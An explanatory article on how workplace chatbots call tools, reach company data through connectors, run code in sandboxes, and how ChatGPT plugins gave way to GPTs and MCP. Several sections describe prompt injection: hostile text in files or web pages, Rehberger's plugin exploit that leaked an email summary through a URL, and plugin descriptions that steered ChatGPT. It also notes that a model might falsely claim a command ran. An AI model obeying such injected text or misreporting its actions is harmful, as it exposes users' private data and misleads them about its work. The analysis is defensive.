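# Early tool use, data connectors and recording in workplace chatbots

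## How a chatbot is given tools and company data

A workplace chatbot is a general chatbot sold to organisations, each of which has an administrator who manages the accounts. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, it could use only its training data and what the user typed or pasted in. From 2023, the makers of these products added the ability to run code, search an organisation's mail and files, act in other applications and record meetings. These additions made chatbots far more useful at work, but they also meant that a mistake or an attacker could affect more data and systems.

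A language model, the component that produces the chatbot's words, still only takes in text and produces more text. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that a model by itself can only "emit text". That text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

### One tool call, step by step

A chatbot uses tools and company data through tool calls. A tool call is structured text from the model that makes other software do something and return the result. In an invented example, Marta manages sales at a furniture maker whose chatbot can access the company's shared drive and mail. She asks it to find last quarter's sales, total them by region and draft an email with the totals to Daniel, the firm's outside accountant. When she presses Enter, her request goes from the company to the chatbot maker's servers. This is the first boundary that data crosses, and it exists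 even for a chatbot with no tools.

On those servers, software assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will work from. Besides Marta's message, it includes a description of each tool on offer. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the form: a name, an explanation of when to use the tool, and a specification of the inputs it accepts. A definition for searching the drive might look like this:

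```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_drive",
  "description": "Search the files that the signed-in user can open.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Words to look for" }
    },
    "required": ["query"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The software puts the tool definitions in the system message, which holds the prompt's standing instructions. The model processes them like any other text, and they take up space in the prompt. OpenAI advises developers to offer fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn because accuracy is higher with a short list.

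From this prompt the model produces a request where it would otherwise have produced an answer:

```json
{ "name": "search_drive", "arguments": { "query": "third quarter sales by region" } }
```

At this point the search has not run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then produces either another request or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until no request remains. Marta's task takes at least three rounds, for a search, a calculation and a draft.

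Most safeguards operate between a tool request and its execution. A program at that point can follow fixed rules to refuse the call, limit the inputs, or stop and ask Marta. Who controls that program depends on the product. On Anthropic's platform for developers, the customer's own code runs most tools, while Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search and code execution. In a finished chatbot like Marta's, the maker runs the program, and her employer mostly works with the settings the maker provides.

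### Searching the drive and running the numbers

The search request now carries Marta's search words to the company that hosts the drive. File names and extracts come back and are added to the prompt. Data has crossed two more boundaries, one in each direction. The return matters more because it puts the contents of a company file in a conversation on the chatbot maker's servers, where the chatbot's retention settings apply rather than the drive's.

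The prompt includes only extracts from a drive, because a drive holds far more text than a prompt can. Selecting these extracts is called retrieval. Usually, software cuts each document into chunks, and a second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. The software stores these embeddings in an index. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding too, finds the nearest chunks and copies them into the prompt. A search for "sales by region" can therefore find a sheet titled "Q3 turnover, north and south".

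The link to the drive is a connector, which makers have also called a "plugin" or an "app". A live connector queries the drive when Marta asks. A synced connector copies and indexes the content in advance, which makes searches faster and often better but creates a second copy of the company's files. That copy needs its own record of who may open each file. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes an hourly update that picks up new files, deletions and permission changes. On that schedule, if a colleague removes Marta's access to a folder at 10:05, the index might not reflect it until 11:00.

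Microsoft's *Connectors overview* makes the same distinction but calls live connectors "federated". It recommends them for sensitive sources that an organisation should not index. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI retired its administrator-managed synced connectors and directed customers to live ones, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

Extracts are enough for a summary, but to total the sales the chatbot needs every row and reliable arithmetic. A model that generates likely text cannot guarantee reliable arithmetic, so it writes a short program instead. Other software copies the spreadsheet into a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the program runs. This is another transfer of the company's data. In the design that OpenAI announced in 2023, the sandbox had temporary disk space, capped resources and no internet access, and it lasted as long as the conversation.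 Without internet access, the program cannot look up an exchange rate, but a faulty or hostile program also cannot send the file directly to an outside system. The program's output, here the regional totals, leaves the sandbox and goes into the prompt like any other result.

### Whose permissions apply

Before each search, the drive's software needs proof that the chatbot may search on Marta's behalf. Most of these connectors use OAuth, a sign-in standard that provides this proof without sharing her password, which would give access to her whole account. When Marta first connects the drive, her browser opens the drive's own sign-in page. She signs in there, reads a list of the permissions the chatbot requests (called "scopes") and approves them. The drive's software then issues a token, a string of characters that represents her approval and that she can later revoke. The chatbot's software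 attaches the token to each search.

According to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT never receives the password, and the tokens stay out of the prompt, which makes them harder to extract through the model with hostile text. But an attacker who can get the model to write a request doesn't need the token, because the software attaches it automatically.

Access of this kind is delegated permission, which means the chatbot can reach only what the person using it can reach. The names of scopes can be misleading. In OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, a guide to connecting Microsoft's file-sharing service, the scope Files.Read.All covers the files that the signed-in user can open, not all the files in the company. A separate scope covers changes to files, but even after it is approved, a ChatGPT administrator must also turn on the actions themselves. Delegated permission also carries over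 any mistakes in the existing permissions. If someone once shared the payroll folder with the whole firm by accident, every employee could already open it, but a chatbot that searches everything makes it much more likely that one of them will.

Some uses do not fit this pattern, such as when OpenAI's workspace agents, assistants that a team shares, answer questions in the messaging service Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a task while each questioner signs in, so the agent generally relies on a shared connection, which uses one account for the team and applies that account's access rights no matter who asks. If that account can open the entire sales drive, a trainee in the channel can get figures from files the trainee could not open, and everyone else in the channel can read the answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise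 and Business* advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to no individual, and to give it only the access the agent needs.

Even with delegated permission, the software checked that Marta may see the sales figures, but nothing checked whether Daniel may. In *Position*, a Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone involved in an exchange, including recipients, should have permission to see any content used in an answer. They say strict access checks should enforce this because filters catch leaks only some of the time. Taken literally, the rule would stop Marta from sending her accountant a total that she is entitled to share. A firm that adopted it would need a way for her to release the figure deliberately.

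### Reading, writing and sending

So far the chatbot has only read data. Drafting the email is a write action, a tool call that changes something, because it adds a draft to Marta's mailbox. This moves the totals back into the company's mail system. When the email is sent, they cross another boundary, to Daniel's firm.

Many of the controls apply at this stage. An administrator can switch off write actions. OpenAI's whitepaper also describes limits on a tool's inputs, such as a rule that the email tool accepts only addresses at approved domains. Such a rule holds whatever the model writes, though someone at Marta's firm would have to remember to approve the accountant's domain. The other familiar control is to ask the user before acting. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The latter is available only for eligible apps or accounts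 and comes with a warning of elevated risk.

Reading data also carries risk, even though it changes no files. According to the same OpenAI page, ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches, so a detail from Marta's spreadsheet could in principle end up in a query to a search engine without her asking for it to be sent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose the sales spreadsheet has a notes column that outside distributors fill in, and one of them types a sentence there that reads like an order to the chatbot. When the sheet's contents are added to the prompt, that sentence is in the same stream of text as Marta's request and the maker's instructions. If the model follows it as though Marta had written it, the distributor has carried out a prompt injection.

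Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the problem comes from what makes language models useful, which is that they follow instructions in text. They cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Developers can label the parts of a prompt and train a model to give some labels more weight, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so.

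Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. David C, then a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same fix to work for prompt injection, because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported the view that this category of flaw may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should concentrate on limiting the harm it can do. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its rules, whereas Marta has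 done nothing unusual and may not notice the attack.

An injected sentence can lead to data theft only if the chatbot meets Willison's three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Marta's chatbot meets all three. It can read the sales drive and her mailbox. The distributors' notes are untrusted, and so is her inbox, because anyone who has her address can put text into it. The chatbot can send data out through the email tool and web search, and possibly through a link or an image in its answer, since loading an image from an outside server sends that server a request that can carry data.

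The theft fails if any one condition is removed. The chatbot's means of sending data out is usually the easiest to remove, because a chatbot that cannot read private files, or cannot read anything from outsiders, is not much use to Marta. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal and self-serve business accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. It does not keep hostile text out of the prompt, so an injected sentence could still falsify her totals. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomed the design but inferred from it that ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode lacks robust protection against a determined attacker.

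The evidence for human approval as an alternative is poor. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests in a programming session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, the "auto mode" of its programming tool Claude Code, would have blocked 89% of those commands. The company also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try prompt injection against three Claude models in that mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded.

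That is a strong result but not a guarantee. Even if the attempts were independent (they came from just 72 scenarios), zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and an attacker can send many emails. The test also covered a programming tool, whereas Marta's chatbot reads a shared drive and a mailbox. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. OpenAI tells its business customers in *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk.

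### The products, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins, among them Code Interpreter, which runs the model's code in a sandbox.
- **November 2023:** Microsoft puts Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works over an organisation's mail and files, on general sale to large customers.
- **November 2024:** Anthropic publishes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.
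- **May 2025:** Anthropic lets Claude connect to outside services through MCP.
- **June 2025:** ChatGPT gains connectors to cloud drives, for all paid users according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Integrates with Dropbox, Google Drive for Business* (2025). It also gains record mode, for meetings of up to 120 minutes, which ITPro's *Latest ChatGPT update lets users record meetings and connect to tools* describes as starting with Team subscribers on Apple computers.
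- **May 2026:** OpenAI makes workspace agents generally available.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI announces ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI lets Enterprise teams use shared connections for recurring tasks.
- **October 2026:** OpenAI retires administrator-managed synced connectors in ChatGPT.

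## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024: the first connections to other companies' software

Plugins were the first way for ChatGPT to use software that OpenAI did not run. When OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, twelve outside companies had built one: Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Half served shoppers, diners or travellers. Slack and Zapier mattered more to offices. Slack carries a company's internal messages. Zapier links other applications, so its plugin alone connected ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Sheets and Trello, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* noted at the time.

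OpenAI supplied two more plugins itself, a web browser and Code Interpreter, which ran the model's code. It also published the source code of a retrieval plugin for searching an organisation's own documents. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a plan for individuals. The wider release of browsing and plugins started on 12 May, according to *Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023).

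### From manifest to call

To make a plugin, a developer needed a web service that ChatGPT could call and two text files describing it. The first file was the manifest, which introduced the plugin to both the user and the model. It was always called ai-plugin.json and always sat in the same public folder of the developer's site, as Anderson, in *Peeking under the hood with ChatGPT plugins*, noted, so anyone could look up how a plugin described itself. An invented haulage firm that delivers furniture might have written this one:

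```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_human": "Northway Freight",
  "name_for_model": "northway_freight",
  "description_for_human": "Track your Northway deliveries.",
  "description_for_model": "Look up a delivery by order number. Use only for Northway orders.",
  "auth": { "type": "none" },
  "api": { "type": "openapi", "url": "/openapi.json" },
  "logo_url": "/logo.png",
  "contact_email": "help@northway.example",
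  "legal_info_url": "/terms"
}
```

The `schema_version` field gives the version of the manifest format. Users see `name_for_human` and `description_for_human` in the plugin store, and the model uses `name_for_model` and `description_for_model`. The `auth` field sets how the service checks who is calling. Northway does not check, but a plugin that opened a mailbox would need the user to sign in. The `api` field points to the second file, and the last three fields hold a logo, a contact address and the legal terms.

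A plugin's description for users did not have to match its description for the model. The user description of the plugin for Tira, an Indian beauty shop, mentioned that it sold beauty products, but the model's description did not, and ChatGPT sent the plugin requests for groceries.

The second file followed OpenAPI, a standard format, unrelated to OpenAI, for describing web services. An OpenAPI file lists the addresses that accept requests and the inputs each one takes. KAYAK's file, for example, had an address for flight searches and an input for the departure point, with a note that the service would estimate it if the user did not give one.

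According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, OpenAI put a compact description of each enabled plugin into a message that the user could not see. The model used these descriptions to decide whether a question called for a plugin, and which one. If Marta had enabled Northway's plugin and asked where her oak tables were, the model would have written a request to Northway containing her order number. The request could also include details that she had not typed, such as her country and state.

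With plugins, the model chose which app to use, unlike on a phone, where the user taps the one they want. The model based its choice partly on text that the competing companies had written about themselves.

### Searching an organisation's documents

The retrieval plugin was an early form of synced connector. A developer ran it on the organisation's own servers, where it indexed files, notes and emails for ChatGPT to search.

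OpenAI considered this plugin one of the safer designs because it only searched and had no outside effects. It saw the main risks as privacy and authorisation, and told developers to load only material they had the right to use and to share in users' sessions. That advice works for a staff handbook that everyone may read, but for a mixed store of contracts and personnel files, a developer would have had to add a check on each person's access rights or leave the sensitive files out.

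The plugin continued after the store it was built for closed. Trendshift reproduces its later documentation, which describes it as a stand-alone search service and marks its use with ChatGPT plugins as deprecated.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the GET-only browser

Before the launch, OpenAI had its own staff and outside testers attack the system (red-teaming). They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse the information that ChatGPT sent them. OpenAI did not publish success rates for these attacks, so outsiders could not judge how much its safeguards had reduced them.

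One safeguard was the slow release, which OpenAI tied to the red-team results. Another was that users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation. OpenAI also reviewed plugins before listing them, though one person did all the reviews.

The browser was also technically limited to GET requests, which are normally used to fetch web pages. Submitting a form normally requires a POST request, so ChatGPT could read a shop's catalogue but could not submit the order form. This limit prevented many purchases, posts and account changes, whatever the model wrote.

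OpenAI acknowledged that the limit reduced some risks without eliminating them. A fetched page can contain hostile instructions, and the request itself can send data out. Web addresses often include extra text, such as search terms, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. If a model adds a customer's name to an address and loads it, whoever runs that server gets the name. Some badly built sites also change data in response to a GET request.

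OpenAI's example code for plugin developers also had an ordinary software flaw. It included an outdated version of MinIO, a storage program, that could reveal passwords and secret keys. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Recent Expansion of ChatGPT Capabilities Unfortunately Includes a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (2023) quoted a warning that attackers were already exploiting the MinIO flaw, although there was no sign that anyone was targeting copies of OpenAI's example.

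### One plugin sets off another

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, first reported plugin weaknesses to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. His early public demonstrations were mostly pranks. In one, ChatGPT's behaviour changed when a plugin fetched a YouTube transcript containing altered text. He then found that a web page could make ChatGPT call the Expedia plugin and search for flights, even though the user had asked it only to visit the page.

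The more serious demonstration came in May. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger describes an attack that used two plugins. WebPilot, a browsing plugin from an outside developer, fetched a web page containing the hostile text. The user had also connected a mailbox through Zapier, which gave the attack access to their email. ChatGPT summarised the latest message, added the summary to an attacker-controlled web address, and had WebPilot load that address. Willison (2023) called it the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins.

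The data left when a plugin fetched a web address, and a GET request is enough for that. WebPilot was not OpenAI's own browser, so this did not directly test that browser's GET-only design.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. Zapier received a properly authorised request and could not detect that a stranger's web page had prompted it. Browsers have long faced a similar attack, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is signed in, but the hostile page normally cannot read the reply. ChatGPT put the reply into the same conversation as the hostile instructions, which could then direct ChatGPT to pass the contents on. Rehberger stressed this difference in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, noting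 that attackers could use plugins to read data as well as change it.

All of these were demonstrations, so they don't show how often real attackers tried the same method. The method would also have worked beyond ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that PDFs could also contain the hostile text, and that Microsoft was preparing to support the same plugins in its Bing chatbot.

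### A survey of the plugin store

Rehberger picked plugins that he could exploit, whereas Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) looked at the whole store in *LLM Platform Security*. They downloaded the manifests, OpenAPI files and privacy policies of the 268 plugins listed on 6 June 2023, and later added a few more plugins. They listed ways plugins, users and the platform could harm one another, then read the files for signs that a plugin could cause such harm. When a plugin looked suspicious, they installed it and tried it in ChatGPT. They revised the list of harms as they went, and finished at the end of July.

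They counted the plugins that showed each kind of risky capability. The rows below may overlap.

| Possible harm | Plugins | One way it could happen |
|---|---:|---|
| Manipulating users | 37 | Recommending false or harmful content |
| Harvesting users' data | 35 | Collecting more of the conversation than the task needs |
| Taking over an account on another service | 27 | Posing as a trusted plugin to collect sign-in details |
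| Capturing all requests on a topic | 14 | Telling the model to use the plugin for every such request |
| Capturing requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Naming another company's service in the description |
| Taking control of the ChatGPT session | 6 | Putting orders to the model in the hidden description |
| Taking over the user's computer | 2 | Asking for passwords or access keys |

These figures measure the opportunity for abuse, and the researchers did not allege malice. A bug, a careless description or the platform's design could produce the same result. In one case, two plugins had the same name and code but different hosts, and the researchers could not establish whether the apparent copy was malicious.

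One example in the session-control category is AMZPRO, a plugin that helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon. Its own description told ChatGPT to reply in English. The researchers enabled the plugin and, without using it, asked a question in Urdu. ChatGPT answered in English, though it would normally have replied in Urdu. The effect was trivial, but it showed that a plugin could change ChatGPT's replies without being called, because the model read every enabled plugin's description from the start of the conversation.

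Expedia wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should use the plugin for any travel question. When the researchers enabled Expedia and two competitors and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which service they preferred. A user might see only a helpful answer and never learn that ChatGPT had chosen the company because of the wording of a hidden description.

The test of a plugin called Magic is probably more worrying for a company. According to its description, ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information such as names and email addresses. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange a trip. The instruction covered only what ChatGPT should ask for, and nothing removed the details it already had, so ChatGPT included them in its request to Magic.

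The survey covered nearly every plugin in the store, so it is strong evidence of what was there. It is weaker evidence of how often each problem would occur in use, because the researchers tried only the plugins that looked suspicious and a model may respond differently the next time.

### What changed in response

Zapier quickly began to require users to approve requests on its own site while signed in. The sign-in matters because hostile text could prompt ChatGPT to open an approval link inside the chat. Saif, a plugin developer whose security team had raised the attack, wrote in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?* that Zapier's extra step made the product worse to use, and asked whether anyone had found a compromise.

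OpenAI relied mainly on rules for developers. Its documentation required them to build a confirmation step for POST requests. After Rehberger's reports, OpenAI added review criteria on user confirmation, as he acknowledged in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*. It also removed Chat with Code, a plugin he had shown could expose a user's source code. He objected that OpenAI was still adding vulnerable plugins to the store and had not fixed the problem in ChatGPT itself.

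His objection seems right, because a rule for developers protects users only if developers follow it or reviewers catch those who do not. Iqbal and colleagues found plugins that broke OpenAI's existing rules, including one whose replies contained instructions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had banned. Developers also ran plugins on their own servers, so they could change them after review. OpenAI's policy was to remove any plugin that changed, but it could do this only if it detected the change.

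OpenAI thanked the three researchers for their findings but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and replied that users and plugins were at risk too. At least one plugin maker told them that it had already reported a problem to OpenAI that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

They recommended that a platform run each plugin in isolation and control what passes between them. Rehberger similarly wanted to stop plugins from calling one another by default. Either change would have blocked or slowed the email theft. It would also have made plugins less useful, because much of their appeal was that users could combine them, for example by looking something up with one and sending the result with another.

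### Why OpenAI closed the store

OpenAI did not give security as its reason for ending plugins. Doubts about demand had surfaced within weeks of the wider release. In June 2023, *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (Rickard, 2023) reported a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins other than browsing lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted the product as it stood. The remark came from a blog post summarising an event with Altman. The publisher later took the post down, so the surviving versions are second-hand. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* described the post as an interview and added that OpenAI had asked for its removal.

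According to the summary, Altman thought that many companies had believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT when they wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Rickard's further explanation was that GPT-4 often picked the wrong plugin or failed partway through a chain of calls. Willison used browsing and Code Interpreter daily but had found no outside plugin worth keeping, and a reviewer for Fast Company Middle East found plugins inferior to the apps and websites they imitated. One reported remark and a few personal experiences are thin evidence, but they all suggest that demand was weak.

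On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user could set up for a particular purpose with instructions, files and tools. A GPT could call outside services through "actions", which kept the plugins' basic design of an OpenAPI description and a way to sign in. Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reported that OpenAI was keeping plugins running for the time being. However, OpenAI took them off ChatGPT's home screen. Just before Christmas it emailed developers suggesting they rebuild their plugins as GPTs, and some protested that plugins could do more.

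OpenAI ended plugins in two steps. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing conversations stopped on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quoted OpenAI as saying that GPTs now had "full feature parity" with plugins.

The move from plugins to GPTs changed who combined the tools. Plugin users could combine services whose makers had never planned for them to work together. A GPT's builder instead chose its actions and wrote its instructions in advance, which made unexpected combinations less likely. Prompt injection was still possible, because a builder could give the same GPT both web search and an action that reached private data.

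Companies also have more control over actions than individual users had over plugins. OpenAI's current guide, *Configuring actions in GPTs*, says that administrators can limit actions to approved domains, and that no action can run if they approve none. ChatGPT may also ask the user before it sends data or acts. *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that OpenAI does not audit or control how the outside service stores or uses the data it receives.

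OpenAI is now phasing out actions too. It ended the creation of new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026 and plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December. Some customers have an extension to 11 February 2027, including workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. OpenAI is moving users to a new product that reuses the name "plugin". Custom actions do not transfer automatically, so a company that rebuilt its plugin as an action in 2024 must replace and test the connection for the second time in under three years.

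### The forecast of open standards

In the launch announcement, OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for how applications present themselves to AI systems, and described its own format as an early attempt. The format was open enough that it might have become a standard. Anderson saw no lock-in to OpenAI in its design, even in the file name, which did not mention the company. Microsoft's plan to support the same plugins briefly made the format look like a shared standard.

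Microsoft then developed its own manifest. The specification (Microsoft, 2023) keeps several of OpenAI's field names but forbids the `api` field, which OpenAI's format requires. A developer who wanted to serve both products therefore had to maintain two manifests, even if both pointed to the same OpenAPI description.

OpenAI was right that a shared standard would emerge, but MCP, from its competitor Anthropic, prevailed over OpenAI's own candidate. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Plugins*, describes plugins built from MCP servers and reusable instructions called skills.

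A plugin can follow a common format and still have a dishonest description. OpenAI's 2026 developer rules ban copycat designs and require clear, accurate names and descriptions. Iqbal and colleagues found plugins in 2023 that would have broken both rules.

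## Code Interpreter: running the model's code on company files

Code Interpreter was one of the two plugins that OpenAI hosted itself, and its successors remained available after the plugin store closed. It let the model write a program in Python, a language that data analysts commonly use, and run it on files the user had uploaded. The program ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, in a sandbox with no internet access, whereas a plugin from Expedia or Zapier sent part of the conversation to another company.

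### The 2023 design

The firewalled sandbox ran Python programs and had temporary disk space and limited resources. A session lasted through the conversation, up to a time limit, so a table loaded by one program was still available to the next. Users could upload files and download what the programs produced, such as a cleaned spreadsheet.

OpenAI's main safety concern was that code from a model might have unintended effects in the real world. It acknowledged that cutting the sandbox off from the internet made it less useful, but wrote, "we believe it's the right initial tradeoff". It pointed to third-party plugins as a "safety-first" method of connecting to the outside world. Two months later, Rehberger showed private email leaving ChatGPT through two of those plugins.

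OpenAI's early user studies found Code Interpreter especially useful for solving maths problems, analysing data and converting files. The company compared it to "a very eager junior programmer", and its work needs roughly as much checking as a junior programmer's.

### From a sales file to a chart

Suppose Marta uploads her third-quarter sales and asks for a chart of the totals by region. A real file might have thousands of rows, but eight are enough here:

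| Row | region | amount |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | North | 640.00 |
| 2 | South | 680.00 |
| 3 | North | 710.00 |
| 4 | South | 420.00 |
| 5 | South | 300.00 |
| 6 | North | 1,250.00 |
| 7 | North | (600.00) |
| 8 | South | 900.00 |

ChatGPT starts by reading the first several rows to learn the column names and the type of data in each, according to UCCS's *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. If it reads five rows of Marta's file, every amount is a plain number, and the model might write a program that assumes the rest are too:

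```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("q3_sales.csv")
sales["amount"] = sales["amount"].astype(float)
totals = sales.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The first line loads pandas, a package (ready-made code that other programs can use) for handling tables. The second reads the file, the third converts the amounts to numbers, and the fourth adds them up for each region. The program stops at the third line:

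```text
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'
```

Python does not accept a number with a comma in it. The error message goes into the prompt like any other tool result, and the model writes a correction. Because the session still holds the table, the new program does not have to load the file again:

```python
amounts = sales["amount"].str.replace(",", "")
sales["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(amounts, errors="coerce")
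totals = sales.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
chart = totals.plot.bar(title="Third-quarter sales by region")
chart.figure.savefig("sales_by_region.png")
```

This time it runs, and Marta gets a tidy bar chart with North at 2,600 and South at 2,300.

The chart is wrong because it omits the refund in row 7. Marta's bookkeeper wrote the refund in brackets, as accountants often do, and pandas cannot read that as a number. The setting `errors="coerce"` replaces such values with blanks, which the sum skips. With the refund subtracted, North sold 2,000 and South came first.

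### What Marta can check

If Marta reads Python, she can find the mistake in the second line of the correction. If she doesn't, she can ask how many rows the program left out, or compare the chart's total of 4,900 with the total of 4,300 in the firm's accounts.

Checking the record of what ran is safer than relying on the model's description of it. ChatGPT lists the commands and their output in an Activity panel. Willison (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that the model's answer might include a false claim that a command ran, but the model cannot fake that log.

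The model can write code that runs correctly but calculates the wrong figure. "Sales" might mean orders placed or invoices paid, and the program will add up whichever column the model chose. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* advises users to upload data with clear column names and one record per row, and to specify the columns and calculations they want. Marta's chart would probably have been right if she had asked the model to "subtract refunds, which are in brackets".

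The file may also be out of date. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) examined the agent that OpenAI released in July 2026 and found that it keeps two copies of an uploaded file, a working copy for the task and one in the user's library. The copies do not synchronise. If Marta corrects the library copy in another task and returns to the first one, the code there will still read the old figures.

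*My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* (Willison, 2025) describes a September 2025 test in which a real job needed several corrections. Willison gave Claude a spreadsheet and a screenshot of a published chart of AI use by firm size, and asked it to recreate the chart. The numbers on the first attempt appeared to be right, but the title overlapped other text, a mistake ChatGPT had also made. Claude then correctly plotted a rolling average over six surveys. Getting curved lines between the points took three more requests, because Claude twice changed how the lines were drawn instead of their shape.

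One task is not enough to estimate an error rate, and Willison warned against using it to rank the two products. He had also used Claude Sonnet 4 and expected the stronger Opus 4.1 to do better. But his test was easier to check than most office work, because he had the finished chart to compare with and could see each fault. Marta has nothing to compare hers with, and a missing refund would not be visible in the result.

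### From a $20 subscription to business plans

Code Interpreter first became widely available through ChatGPT Plus, a plan for individuals that cost $20 a month. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would roll out to all Plus subscribers over the following week. Pastis (2023) reported in *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’ ...* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought it might be the most useful AI application so far. An employee with a Plus subscription could analyse a company file in a personal account that no company administrator managed.

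OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August 2023. The plan included unlimited use of Code Interpreter, which OpenAI had renamed "advanced data analysis". Employers got a console for managing members, sign-in through the company's own login system, and usage statistics. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on business data or conversations. These terms covered who could use the product and what happened to the data, but did not make the arithmetic any easier to verify.

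OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) that teams at more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, it counted companies with ChatGPT accounts registered to a corporate email domain. A few employees signing up could be enough for a company to count, so the figure is better evidence that staff tried ChatGPT than that companies chose it. The announcement also quoted Asana's head of data systems, who said the Enterprise plan saved an average of an hour of research time per day. This is a customer's estimate in a sales announcement, with no comparison group.

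In May 2024 OpenAI let Plus, Team and Enterprise users add files to ChatGPT directly from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, without downloading and re-uploading them. OpenAI's *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* also introduced interactive, customisable tables and charts. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, ChatGPT had a sidebar for Excel and Google Sheets that builds, updates and explains workbooks. In September OpenAI added a Data plugin for analysing connected business data.

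### Claude moves from the browser to a server

In Anthropic's first version, the analysis tool of October 2024, Claude instead wrote JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and the user's own browser ran it.

On 9 September 2025 Anthropic began previewing a second version, called "Upgraded file creation and analysis". This one ran code on a server, much as ChatGPT did, and could produce spreadsheets, documents, slides and PDFs. Willison found that it had 9 GB of memory and about 5 GB of disk space. It accepted files of up to 30 MB, compared with 512 MB for ChatGPT, which could matter to a company with large databases.

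Claude's sandbox could also install extra packages, which ChatGPT's could not do at the time. This required some internet access, so Anthropic routed the sandbox's traffic through a proxy that allowed requests only to approved addresses. These covered sites that distribute packages, the code-hosting service GitHub, and Anthropic's own services. The proxy blocked the other sites Willison tried.

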